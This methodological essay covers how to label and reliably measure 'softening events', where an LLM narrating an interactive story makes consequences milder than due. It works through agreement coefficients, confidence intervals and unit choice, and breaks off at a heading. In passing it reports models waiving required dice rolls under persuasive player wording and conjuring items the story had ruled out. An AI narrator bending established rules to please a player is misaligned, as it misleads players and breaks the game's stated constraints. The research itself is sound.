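# Inter-coder reliability and LLM-judge validation for labelling softened consequences in model narration

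## What is a softening event, and why must its labels be checked?

A large language model can narrate an interactive story. In each turn, the player writes what one character does and the model writes what happens as a result. A softening event is a point where the narration makes a consequence milder than the established situation called for. For example, a fall that should have killed the character leaves a bruise, or enemies with every reason to shoot her change their minds.

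People have to read the text to label softening events, or instruct a second language model to do so, because the same sentence may be a softening in one story and a fair outcome in another. A word search cannot make that distinction. Both people and models make labelling errors that change the final count, so researchers check how closely independent readers' labels agree (inter-coder reliability) and test the second model's labels against human ones (LLM-judge validation).

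### How a model narrates a story

*Elsewise* (2026), a system for writing interactive stories, has a typical set-up. The story's author describes a world and its characters, marks one character as the protagonist, and adds a list of rules, each pairing a condition with an effect. During play, the model acts as game master, the person who describes the world and referees the action in tabletop games such as *Dungeons & Dragons*. The player controls only the protagonist, and the model writes everything else, including what the other characters say and do.

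The model therefore usually decides how bad the consequences are. A player who writes that the protagonist jumps a gap has stated an attempt, and the model's next paragraph settles whether she lands, what the landing does to her and whether anyone comes to help. Some systems add a separate component to rule on the player's action. In *CriticaLLM* (2026), an automated game master for *Dungeons & Dragons*, this component decides whether the rules and the story allow the action. *CriticaLLM* describes the component as a judge, but it works during the game, whereas the LLM judges that researchers use for measurement label the text afterwards.

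### Due severity and depicted severity

Softening occurs when a consequence's depicted severity is lower than its due severity. Depicted severity is how bad the consequence is in the narration, and due severity is how bad it should have been, given the story's facts and rules. Softening can take the form of a downgraded injury, a rescue, or an unearned second chance.

A raw count of softening events means little without the number of opportunities for them. An at-risk moment is a point in the story where a harmful consequence was due, whether or not the narration softened it. The softening rate is then

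softening rate = softening events ÷ at-risk moments

so that ten softening events among ten at-risk moments give a rate of 100%, and ten among a hundred give 10%.

A mild outcome is a softening event only if it is less severe than the situation warrants. A survivable fall from a cliff doesn't qualify if an earlier turn established deep snow below, or if the game uses dice and the player rolled well. The same is true when guards look away because the character bribed them. Coders therefore have to work out the due severity from the story, and the rules for doing so need careful writing.

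### The climber

Take an invented scene. The protagonist is climbing a wall above a stone courtyard. She has no rope, and the guards below have sworn to kill her. The player writes that she keeps going, and the model narrates:

> Her hand slips, and she falls twelve metres towards the stone. An awning catches her. She gets up with a sprained wrist. A stranger hurries over and bandages it. The guards close in, look at her for a long moment, and let her go with a warning.

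The awning is a possible rescue. A twelve-metre fall onto stone would usually kill or cripple her, and the story did not mention an awning until she needed one. The sprained wrist is a possible downgraded injury, since one might expect broken bones even with canvas breaking the fall. The warning is a possible second chance, because the guards swore to kill her and she has done nothing since to change their minds.

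The bandage is harder to classify. It looks like softening because the stranger appears without explanation, asks for nothing and relieves her of a handicap that she would otherwise have carried into the next scene. But the wrist is just as sprained as before, and people do sometimes help strangers. The label depends on whether the harm is the injury or the trouble it would cause later, which the one-sentence definition of a softening event doesn't specify.

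Real narration is at least as hard to label. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), a benchmark for consistency in interactive stories, includes a game based on the film *Predator* in which the player sets a ship's self-destruct for 60 seconds and activates the escape pod. The model narrates that the sequence halts to await confirmation, and gives no reason. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* classes this as blocking a player's action without adequate cause. A coder could label it as softening because the explosion that was due never came. But the same reply also leaves the escape pod dormant, so the player is stuck on board, which is not a mild result.

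### Do models favour mild outcomes?

Researchers have suspected for a few years that language models soften consequences. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared human film synopses with synopses that GPT-4, then a leading model, wrote from the same premises. GPT-4 wrote far fewer plots that end badly. Steady declines made up 14.6% of the human synopses but only 1.3% of GPT-4's, and plots with a fall, a recovery and a second fall made up 9.3% of the human synopses but only 1.7% of GPT-4's. They suggest reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training stage that rewards answers people rate highly, as one possible cause. For interactive stories, Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2025) remark in *PAYADOR* that models tend to satisfy the player's expectations even if that means changing the world "without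 a justifiable reason", and that the models do not detect the change. In their example from AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that a language model narrates, the player reaches for a bazooka and the narration establishes that there is none, but when the player insists, the bazooka appears in the bag.

On the release page for *Wayfarer 12B*, a model trained to let characters fail and die, AI Dungeon writes that players have complained "over and over" that modern models are too nice to them. This shows that the complaint exists, but it is weak evidence of how often softening happens, because the company is describing its customers' complaints while offering a remedy.

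The closest measurement from 2026 comes from *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 22 models as referees for a horror role-playing game in which risky actions require a dice roll. Of the 5,376 player statements in the test, 4,608 described an action that needed a roll. A quarter of the statements were plain, and the rest used persuasive wording, such as a claim of expertise or a specious argument that rough bricks make a wall easy to climb. On average, the models waived 9.26% of the required rolls and granted success. Wording made a large difference. GPT-5.4, for example, waived about 8% of required rolls after plain statements and 43% after specious arguments. Some models were much stricter, and Claude Sonnet 5 ruled wrongly on only 3.11% of all statements.

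The 9.26% figure is not a softening rate, because most of the statements were attempts to persuade the referee, and a player whose roll was waived might have rolled well anyway. Chen and colleagues also kept only scenarios where several experienced game masters agreed that a roll was necessary, and they left out social skills because human game masters differ widely on them. That is sensible for a benchmark, but someone coding ordinary play has to label whatever the model wrote, including cases like the guards.

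Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied related properties of fiction in *Narrative Flattening*. They had versions of OLMo, an open model, from successive training stages continue stories from *The New Yorker*. A classifier marked about 47% of sentences as conflict when the model had only learned to predict text, and about 7.5% after the later training that turns it into an assistant, compared with about 20% in the human originals. Sadness and loss stayed comparatively stable, so the later training did not simply make everything cheerful. The emotional tone of a sentence is also different from what happens to a character.

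Endings show a similar tendency. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) found in *StoryScope* that 47% of AI stories resolve through inner understanding or acceptance, compared with 27% of human ones. Yet Gemini, one of the five models they studied, gave 88% of its stories bleak and oppressive settings. A grim setting can evidently go with a gentle ending, so a coder should not take the setting as a sign that the story is harsh. In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a model guess how stories would end. In the last fifth of a story, about 61% of guesses were wrong for *New Yorker* fiction and about 22% for stories by leading language models. This is evidence that the models' stories resolve early, but a predictable ending may still be a harsh one, such as a death.

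*Too Good to be Bad* (2025), which is more directly relevant to the guards, reports that models play less moral characters less faithfully. If that carries over to narration, some second chances may occur because the model plays killers badly, rather than because it favours the protagonist.

This evidence makes softening a reasonable thing to look for, but it does not show how often softening occurs, because none of these studies compared the harm that was due with the harm that was narrated. A renewed search in December 2026 found no published codebook for softening events with reliability results. The available evidence on how to label them comes from related tasks: coding violence on television, annotating narratives, and recent tests of LLM judges on other kinds of text. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026),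 a survey of the field, recommends separate metrics for individual features of narrative over a single benchmark of story quality, which gives some support for measuring a softening rate.

### One scene, two softening rates

A coder is a person who labels text by following a codebook, a written set of definitions, decision rules and examples. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to apply the codebook. Suppose two coders receive the climber's scene with a codebook that contains only the definitions above.

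| Part of the scene | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall and awning | At risk, softened | At risk, softened |
| Sprained wrist | Part of the fall | At risk, not softened |
| Bandage | No new risk | At risk, not softened |
| Guards' warning | At risk, softened | At risk, softened |
| Softening rate | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

Coder A treats the fall and its result as one event. Coder B separates them and reasons that a sprained wrist is about what the climber should expect once the awning has caught her. B also counts the injured wrist as a continuing risk, which the bandage reduces but doesn't remove. Both coders found the same two softening events, but B's rate is half of A's because B's denominator is twice as large.

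The coders could also disagree about the softening events. If B decided that a courtyard may well have awnings and that the fall therefore ended fairly, B's rate would drop to 1 of 4, or 25%. A careful coder could reach any of these readings. But if A had coded one model's stories and B another's, the difference between the coders would look like a difference between the models.

### Reliability and validity

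Reliability is the extent to which independent coders, or repeated runs of an LLM judge, give the same labels. The simplest measure is the percentage of labels that match. Because some labels match by chance, researchers usually report a coefficient that corrects for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha.

Validity is how far the labels measure what they are meant to measure. Coders can agree perfectly and still produce invalid labels. Suppose the codebook gains a rule that any injury counts as the full consequence of a fall. Both coders would then label the fall that sprained the climber's wrist "not softened", and both would be wrong, because the fall should have killed or crippled her. Further training would only make them apply the bad rule more consistently. Someone has to compare the rule with the definition of softening and rewrite it.

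Low reliability is still a warning about validity, because when A and B give the same passage contradictory labels under the same definition, at least one of the labels must be wrong.

The distinction matters just as much for LLM judges. Russell and colleagues used a model to label 304 narrative features in each of their stories. Over five repeated runs, its labels agreed at an alpha of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. On 240 items that people also labelled, the average kappa between human and model was 0.84. The alpha shows that the model labels consistently, while the kappa is better evidence of validity, but only to the extent that the human labels are right. A judge that had learned the faulty rule about injuries would agree very well with coders who followed it.

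Sui and colleagues describe a possible validity failure in a widely used test of creative writing. The test's LLM judge scores stories on 22 criteria, and it gave GPT-5.2's stories 83.8 and *New Yorker* fiction 78.6. Sui and colleagues find it implausible that single-pass model stories are really better, and note that none of the criteria directly measures narrative tension. If they are right, identical scores on a second run would show only that the judge consistently leaves out tension.

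## How is agreement between coders measured?

Researchers can correct the percentage of matching labels for chance agreement in several ways. For rare events such as rescues, the choice of correction can change the agreement score from mediocre to nearly perfect on the same labels.

In a hypothetical study, coders A and B read the same 200 at-risk moments and mark each one "rescue" or "no rescue". The list of moments is fixed, so they can't disagree about where one moment ends and the next begins. Disagreement about boundaries is a separate problem with its own measures. Their labels are as follows.

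| | B: rescue | B: no rescue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rescue | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| A: no rescue | 8 | 174 | 182 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

### Percent agreement

Percent agreement is the number of moments with matching labels divided by the number of moments:

percent agreement = (12 + 174) ÷ 200 = 0.93

This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because in 174 of the 186 matches neither coder marked a rescue, and such matches often happen by chance. If A had marked 9% of the moments as rescues at random and B had marked 10%, they would still have matched about 83% of the time. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives a more extreme example. When 95% of items belong under one label, two coders who label at random in those proportions agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance. Chance can inflate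 raw agreement between an LLM judge and a person in the same way.

### Kappa, alpha and AC1

Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 have the same general form:

coefficient = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, here 0.93, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement the coders reached beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached beyond chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The two coefficients differ only in Pₑ.

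For kappa, chance means that each coder hands out labels at random but at his or her own usual rate. Let *a* be the share of moments that A marks as rescues (18 of 200, or 0.09) and *b* the share that B marks (20 of 200, or 0.10). Then

Pₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = 0.009 + 0.819 = 0.828

kappa = (0.93 − 0.828) ÷ (1 − 0.828) = 0.59

Alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

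Dₒ is the observed disagreement, here 14 moments in 200, or 0.07. Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. To find it, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, pools all the labels without regard to who gave them. The pool here holds 400 labels, of which 38 are "rescue" and 362 are "no rescue". Dₑ is the probability that two labels drawn from this pool, without putting the first one back, are different:

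Dₑ = (2 × 38 × 362) ÷ (400 × 399) = 0.172

alpha = 1 − 0.07 ÷ 0.172 = 0.59

With more than two coders, alpha uses every ordered pair of labels that a moment received. Each pair has a weight of 1 ÷ (*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of coders who labelled that moment, so the twelve ordered pairs from a moment with four labels have a total weight of four. A moment with only one label forms no pairs and is left out. Alpha can therefore be used when some coders skipped some moments.

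AC1 is the work of the statistician Kilem Gwet. It uses the average of the two coders' rates, *p* = (*a* + *b*) ÷ 2 = 0.095, and a different chance term:

Pₑ = 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.172

AC1 = (0.93 − 0.172) ÷ (1 − 0.172) = 0.92

A simpler figure, positive agreement, leaves out the 174 moments where neither coder saw a rescue. It counts the joint rescues twice, once for each coder, and divides by all the "rescue" labels that the two coders gave:

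positive agreement = (2 × 12) ÷ (2 × 12 + 6 + 8) = 0.63

The matching figure for "no rescue" is 348 ÷ 362, or 0.96.

### Why rare labels separate the numbers

The same set of labels has produced 0.93, 0.92, 0.63 and 0.59 because rescues are rare. If the coders had disagreed on the same 14 moments but agreed on 93 rescues and 93 non-rescues, percent agreement would still be 0.93, and kappa and AC1 would both be 0.86. As rescues become rarer, kappa's chance term rises from 0.5 towards 1. This leaves less room above chance, so each disagreement lowers kappa more. AC1's chance term instead falls from 0.5 towards 0. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that it can never exceed 0.5.

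Kappa can be 0 even when coders agree on almost every item. This happens when one coder never uses the rare label and the other uses it at least once. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about AI harms, reports kappas of 0 for subsets where one annotator always chose the common label. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and had a kappa of 0.00. They agreed on all 14 for another attribute, and the paper again reports 0.00. If all the scores for that attribute were identical, kappa is actually undefined, because the formula gives 0 ÷ 0. *Whose Safety?* (2026) treats such a case as undefined and reports percent agreement and AC1 instead.

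Artstein and Poesio defend the low values. Reliability, on their account, is the ability to tell categories apart, and when one category is very common, coders can agree often without telling anything apart. What remains to be tested is whether they agree on the rare category. They show this with a small formula for two coders who use the labels equally often. Let *d* be the share of moments that both coders call rescues and *e* half the share on which they disagree. Then

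kappa = *d* ÷ (*d* + *e*) − *e* ÷ (1 − *d* − *e*)

In the invented study *d* is 0.06 and *e* is 0.035, so the formula gives 0.63 − 0.04 = 0.59. A's and B's rates differ slightly, but not enough to matter. The first term is the positive agreement, and the second shrinks as rescues and disagreements become rarer. For a rare label, kappa therefore mostly measures whether the coders find the same events. Here at least one coder saw a rescue at 26 moments, and both did at only 12 of those. For anyone who wants to count rescues, the kappa of 0.59 describes this much better than the raw agreement of 0.93.

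### The dispute between kappa and AC1

In *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of his handbook, Gwet objects to kappa's chance term, *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). He argues that it is a probability of agreement only if the two coders' labels are independent of each other. The labels plainly aren't independent when coders agree on most items, so he sees no reason to subtract a quantity that doesn't describe anything that happened during the coding.

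AC1 instead assumes that coders are certain about some moments and flip a fair coin for the rest. The share of moments with at least one coin flip is unknown, so Gwet approximates it by 4*p*(1 − *p*), because an even split between labels may be a sign of guessing. In the invented study, this is 34% of the moments. Coders would agree on half of these by chance, which gives the 0.172 above.

*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-authored, used interviews with 67 patients in which pairs drawn from nine raters diagnosed personality disorders. AC1 was more stable than kappa when a disorder was rare. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators had a mean pairwise agreement of 0.89 and an AC1 of 0.88, but Fleiss' kappa, a coefficient for more than two coders, was only 0.25, with a confidence interval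 that included zero.

Vach and Gerke (2023) argue against AC1 in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They point out that 2*p*(1 − *p*) is the probability that two independent coders with the same rate *p* disagree, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement and can be high when there is no real agreement. In their example, the two raters each call 90% of cases positive and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. Similarly, in the invented study, coders who labelled at random at A's and B's rates would have an expected agreement of 0.828 and an AC1 of about 0.79.

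Vach and Gerke also reject the claim that AC1 is the less biased estimate. Gwet measured the bias against a "true" value that he had defined within AC1's framework, so AC1 predictably came closer to it.

In *Multi-Label Agreement*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) treat the two coefficients as measures of different things. They ask researchers to name a main coefficient in advance, so that nobody picks the most flattering one afterwards, and to report it with raw agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. They argue that whether agreement on absences should count depends on the task. An aircraft engineer who leaves a box unticked on a defect checklist has inspected the part and found it sound, so two matching blanks are real evidence. Coders who work through a list of at-risk moments are in a similar position, so their 174 joint negatives have some value.

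Researchers studying softening mostly need to know whether coders find the same softening events, and AC1 gives little information about that. Alpha or kappa with positive agreement is the better main result, and AC1 can be reported alongside it for readers who want it.

Reporting a single coefficient for the whole codebook compounds the problem. Menzner and Leidner show that an overall coefficient is a weighted average of the coefficients for each label, with weights that depend on the chance term. If rescues occur at 9.5% of moments and second chances at 1%, second chances carry about 10% of the weight in an overall coefficient calculated the way alpha is, and about 54% in an overall AC1. Reporting a separate coefficient for each label avoids this problem.

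### Alpha is not kappa

When two coders use unordered labels and none are missing, alpha matches Scott's pi, a coefficient from 1955, apart from a small-sample correction. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing an agreement measure, incorrectly states that alpha is mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa in this case. This mistake is common, and the invented study may encourage it because alpha and kappa are both 0.59 there.

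Pi has the same form as kappa but uses the pooled rate *p* for both coders, so Pₑ = *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Alpha multiplies pi's chance disagreement, 1 − Pₑ, by *M* ÷ (*M* − 1), where *M* is the total number of labels. With 400 labels, this correction raises the coefficient only from 0.593 to 0.594.

The gap between alpha and kappa can be much larger, because it depends on how differently the coders use the labels. Suppose that, of another 200 moments, both coders label 60 as rescues, B alone labels 80 more as rescues, and neither labels the remaining 60 as rescues. A's rate is then 30% and B's is 70%, which gives a kappa of 0.31 and an alpha of 0.20. Kappa is higher because its chance term uses each coder's own rate, which leaves part of their disagreement uncounted.

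Artstein and Poesio recommend pi or alpha for testing a codebook, since the aim is to learn what would happen if other people applied it, and a codebook that one person reads strictly and another loosely is less reproducible. They add that the difference from Cohen's kappa is usually small and shrinks as the number of coders grows. They also note that Fleiss' kappa, despite its name, generalises pi to more than two coders, not Cohen's kappa.

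### Injuries on a scale

Rescue or no rescue is a yes-or-no label, but injuries come in degrees. Suppose A and B now rate the depicted severity of ten injuries from 0 (unhurt) to 4 (dead), and produce these pairs, with A's rating first:

(0,0), (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (2,2), (3,2), (3,3), (1,1), (4,4), (0,1)

Seven pairs match and three are one step apart. If we ignore the order of the categories, every mismatch counts as 1, so Dₒ is 3 ÷ 10 = 0.30. Two ratings drawn at random from the pool of twenty would differ with probability 0.805, so alpha is 1 − 0.30 ÷ 0.805 = 0.63.

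That treats a bruise rated as a sprain as no better a match than a bruise rated as a death. Alpha can also weight mismatches by distance, commonly the squared difference between the two ratings. One step then counts as 1, two steps as 4 and four steps as 16. The three mismatches are all single steps, so Dₒ remains 0.30, but Dₑ rises to 2.92 because random pairs would often be several steps apart. Alpha is now 1 − 0.30 ÷ 2.92 = 0.90.

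Alpha with squared distances can also be lower than alpha for unordered categories. If the last pair were (0,4) instead of (0,1), alpha for unordered categories would still be 0.63, but alpha with squared distances would fall to 0.46. A measure of severity should reflect the size of that disagreement, since one coder has the character unhurt and the other has her dead.

Weighted kappa applies the same idea to two coders. It is also 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ, but Dₑ comes from each coder's own distribution of ratings instead of the pooled ratings. For the ten original pairs, it is 0.89 with squared distances, usually called quadratic weights. With linear weights, a two-step disagreement counts twice as much as a one-step disagreement. In the study of geospatial models, the raters' disagreements about ease of access were all between levels 2 and 3, and the quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.912, higher than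 the unweighted kappa.

Researchers should justify their choice of distance because it changes the result so much. Squared distances are appropriate if the steps between categories are equal in size, but it is hard to argue that the step from unhurt to bruised equals the step from gravely injured to dead. Krippendorff's ordinal distance avoids this assumption by using only the ranking of the categories and the number of ratings that fall between them. For the ten original pairs, it gives an alpha of 0.88, while unsquared differences give 0.78. Artstein and Poesio warn that the freedom to choose a distance makes alpha values harder to interpret, so researchers should choose it before they see the ratings and report it with the result.

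Even a well-chosen distance can hide disagreement about whether a consequence was softened. Suppose the due severity was 3, and coders A and B rated the depicted severity (3,2). The injury counts as softened under B's rating but not under A's. Squared distances give little weight to this one-step difference, even though it changes the label. Krippendorff's procedure evaluates one variable at a time, so a study that uses severity scales should report alpha separately for due severity, depicted severity and the softening label derived from them.

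### When coders mark only what they notice

Sometimes coders read a transcript and highlight the softening events they notice, rather than labelling a list of moments. The number of moments that neither coder marked is then unknown, so the bottom-right cell of the table can't be filled in, and kappa, alpha and AC1 can't be calculated.

The usual measure in this case is F1. Treat A's marks as if they were the correct answers. Precision is the share of B's marks that A also made (12 of 20, or 0.60), and recall is the share of A's marks that B also made (12 of 18, or 0.67). F1 is their harmonic mean:

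F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.63

Swapping the coders swaps precision and recall and leaves F1 unchanged. *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval* (Hripcsak and Rothschild, 2005) shows that F1 always equals positive agreement and that kappa approaches F1 as the number of joint negatives grows. In the invented study, raising the joint negatives from 174 to 1,740 would raise kappa from 0.59 to 0.63. So F1's lack of chance correction matters little when softening events make up only a few sentences of a long transcript.

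Kappa also depends on the number of joint negatives. With only 20, kappa would fall to 0.37, although the coders would have found the same rescues as before. A codebook that lists every small danger as an at-risk moment will therefore tend to show a higher kappa than one that lists only serious threats. F1 does not depend on that choice. But the marks alone can't give a softening rate, because its denominator is the number of at-risk moments.

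James sorts the available measures by type of data, number of coders and whether labels can be missing. For softening, the choice looks roughly like this.

| What the coders record | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Rescue or no rescue at every listed moment | Alpha, or kappa for two coders, with positive agreement |
| The same, with some labels missing | Alpha |
| Severity from 0 to 4 | Alpha with an ordinal distance, or weighted kappa for two coders |
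| Only the softening events they notice | F1 |

James also rates AC1 as less sensitive to imbalanced labels (low) than kappa (high). This fairly describes how people experience the two coefficients, but given Vach and Gerke's argument, AC1's low sensitivity shouldn't count as a simple advantage, because part of kappa's sensitivity makes it useful for rare events.

### How certain is the coefficient?

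A kappa of 0.59 from 200 moments is an estimate, and another 200 moments would give a different one. If the moments were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.40 to 0.79, which is wide because so few of the moments involve a rescue. Smaller samples can give much wider intervals. *sklarsomega* (2018) reanalyses an example of Krippendorff's with four coders and twelve items, where alpha is 0.74 and the interval runs from 0.39 to 1.00.

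According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff advises using a sample in which each category occurs often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. At A's and B's rates, the expected number of chance agreements on rescues in 200 moments is 1.8, so reaching five would take about 550 moments.

Moments from the same story are also not independent. Suppose an early turn mentions that the protagonist wears enchanted armour, and coder A takes it to stop arrows while coder B doesn't. They may then disagree at every volley for the rest of the story. Ten such disagreements would all come from one difference in reading, so a method that treats them as independent will make the interval too narrow.

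The remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole transcripts. A computer draws transcripts at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original sample, so some transcripts appear more than once and others not at all. Each transcript keeps all its moments and every coder's labels for them. The computer calculates the coefficient for this new sample, repeats the process several thousand times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) states the rule for its own data that clusters should be resampled and rows never should, because resampling correlated rows repeats the error the method is meant to avoid.

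How much wider the interval becomes depends on the data. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranked language models using 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six. Resampling groups instead of single comparisons widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27%. A 27% increase would give the invented study an interval of about 0.35 to 0.84. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical answers, resampling whole responses instead of sections moved either end of the interval by at most 3 percentage points. Neither study resampled stories, where a single disputed fact can affect dozens of later turns, so these figures are only a rough guide.

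The confidence intervals that software reports for alpha need a separate check, because some are far too narrow. *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), which describes an R package, found this problem with the bootstrap that Krippendorff recommended and two other packages use. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 74% of the time. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) reports that coverage is especially bad in small samples. When transcripts are the unit, sample size is the number of transcripts, however many moments each contains, so two hundred moments from forty transcripts are more informative than two hundred from five.

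### What counts as good enough?

Researchers usually compare their coefficient with one of two sets of cut-offs. Under Krippendorff's, which come from content analysis, data are reliable above 0.80 and support only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80. Landis and Koch proposed the other set in 1977, and it is common in medicine. On their scale, agreement is slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that.

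The invented study's 0.59 is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale and too low for even a tentative conclusion on Krippendorff's. A value of 0.65 would be "substantial" on the former and still too low on the latter. Neither standard is well justified. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their divisions were arbitrary. Krippendorff proposed the 0.67 boundary very cautiously, according to Artstein and Poesio, and later treated 0.80 as the minimum for any serious purpose, calling it "a pretty low standard". The Landis and Koch labels were also meant for kappa. Vach and Gerke object to using them with AC1, and the coders who never read the stories illustrate the problem, since their AC1 of 0.79 would count as "substantial" agreement.

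Halpin (2024), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, finds other rules in use, such as 0.80 on at least 95% of the codes, and argues that the threshold should depend on the purpose. Someone defining a meaningful change in symptoms for a clinical trial should require higher agreement than someone exploring a complex codebook. That seems right, but Halpin also allows a lower threshold for small samples, which is harder to accept because a small sample makes the coefficient less certain. James reports a proposal to drop universal cut-offs for subjective tasks and instead compare the result with the agreement reached when the same coding is repeated. This comparison is not yet possible for softening events because no one has repeated the coding.

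A fixed threshold also can't distinguish random disagreement from a consistent difference between coders, and the consistent difference is often worse for a softening rate. Suppose the first table were changed so that both coders still marked 12 rescues together, but A marked none alone and B marked 14 alone. There would still be 14 disagreements, and percent agreement, alpha, AC1 and positive agreement would not change. Kappa would rise slightly, from 0.593 to 0.599. But A would now find rescues at 6% of the moments and B at 13%, compared with 9% and 10% originally. No threshold on any of these coefficients would detect that gap. If each coder labelled only one of two models, the gap could be mistaken for a difference between the models. Each coder's rate therefore has to be reported next to the coefficient.

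## How is narration divided into events that can be scored?

The coders in the invented study received a finished list of 200 at-risk moments. In practice, someone has to draw up that list from continuous text, which researchers call unitizing. How they divide the text can change the result a great deal. For example, B's finer division of the climber's scene halved the softening rate.

### Four units for one scene

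If a coder thinks the awning, the sprained wrist and the warning are all milder than the situation called for, and the bandage is ordinary help, the number of softened consequences they count still depends on the unit being scored.

| Unit | Units in the scene | Softened | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's turn | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Sentence | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Clause | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| Freely marked span | Unknown | 2 or 3 | None |
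| At-risk moment with its outcome | 2 | 2 | 100% |

Turns are the easiest unit because the software records where each one starts and stops. But a turn can contain several dangers, and some models write longer turns than others. If two models each soften 20% of at-risk moments, but one puts a single danger in each turn and the other puts three, then 20% of the first model's turns and 49% of the second's will contain a softening event, assuming the outcomes are independent.

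If the units are sentences or clauses, the rate depends on how wordy the narration is. Five extra sentences describing the courtyard would lower the sentence rate from 60% to 30% without changing what happens to the climber. The sentence about the awning also makes little sense without the fall before it. Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, warns about convenient units of this kind. For example, thirty-second intervals of a talk show are easy to count but can separate a question from its answer.

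Marking spans freely lets a coder follow the story more closely. However, coders may differ on whether to highlight the awning and the wrist together or separately, and their highlights don't provide a total number of events to use as a denominator.

The at-risk moment with its outcome requires the most judgement from coders, but it is the only one of these units that matches the definition of the softening rate. It pairs a danger with its outcome, even if the two are far apart in the text. In this scene, the fall leads to a sprained wrist, and the guards' approach leads to a warning. The codebook still has to define when a new moment begins, or coders will split the scene as B did. A workable rule is that a new moment begins only when there is a new source of harm. The sprain results from the fall and the bandage treats the sprain, so both belong to the outcome of the fall.

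Scoring by turn and scoring by at-risk moment both give a rate of 100% here, but only by coincidence. If the guards had killed the climber, the turn would still contain a softening event, but the rate for at-risk moments would be 1 of 2.

### Marking dangers before outcomes

Coders should list the at-risk moments before they label any outcomes, because knowing the outcome affects which dangers they notice. A dramatic rescue draws attention to the danger before it. Suppose a transcript contains 20 at-risk moments, 8 of them softened. A coder who notices all 8 but only 6 of the other 12 will report a rate of 57% instead of 40%. The reported rate can also be too low, if coders remember deaths more readily than quiet escapes. Knowing the outcome can also change a coder's view of what consequence was due, since a twelve-metre fall seems more survivable to someone who has already read that an awning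 broke it.

One solution is to reveal the text one sentence at a time. The coder stops when a danger is established, lists the moment, records its due severity, and only then reads on. Revealing whole turns would not be enough in the climber example, because the fall and the awning are in the same turn.

*Developing a Guideline for the Labovian-Structural Analysis of Oral Narratives in Japanese* (Watahiki, Doi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest precedent for fixing the units first. In interviews about caring for a family member with dementia, three annotators marked where each narrative began and ended and labelled what each clause did in it, such as setting the scene or reporting the outcome. They first did both tasks together, but the researchers found that mismatched narrative boundaries distorted the clause labels, so they separated the tasks and settled the boundaries by discussion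 before labelling. This supports agreeing on units first, but the study did not test whether hiding outcomes helps.

### Late and shared outcomes

Some consequences arrive several turns after the danger. Suppose the captain of the guard has the climber seized and hanged three turns after the warning. A coder who labelled the warning immediately would have recorded a second chance, although it only delayed the punishment. The coder should therefore leave the entry open until the danger is resolved, and record both where it arose and where it was resolved.

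Some dangers never come up again, so the codebook needs a limit on how long coders wait for the harm, such as the end of the scene or ten further turns. If the limit passes and nothing in the story explains why the harm never came, the coder can label the moment as softened. If the transcript ends before the limit, the outcome is unknown. How researchers count unknown outcomes can change the softening rate a lot. With 12 softened moments, 12 unsoftened and 6 unknown, the rate is 50% if they leave out the unknown ones, 60% if they count them as softened and 40% if they count them as unsoftened. The safest choice is to leave them out and report their number.

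One outcome can also end two dangers. If a giant eagle carries the climber off a burning balcony with the guards below, there are two at-risk moments but only one rescue, because the fire and the guards are separate sources of harm. If the story contains one other danger, which ends in full harm, the softening rate is 2 of 3 when the rescue counts for both dangers and 1 of 2 when it counts once. 2 of 3 fits the definition of the rate better, because the denominator is at-risk moments. Coders can give both entries the same outcome number so that researchers can still count separate rescues and don't mistake the two entries for independent evidence.

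### Comparing boundaries

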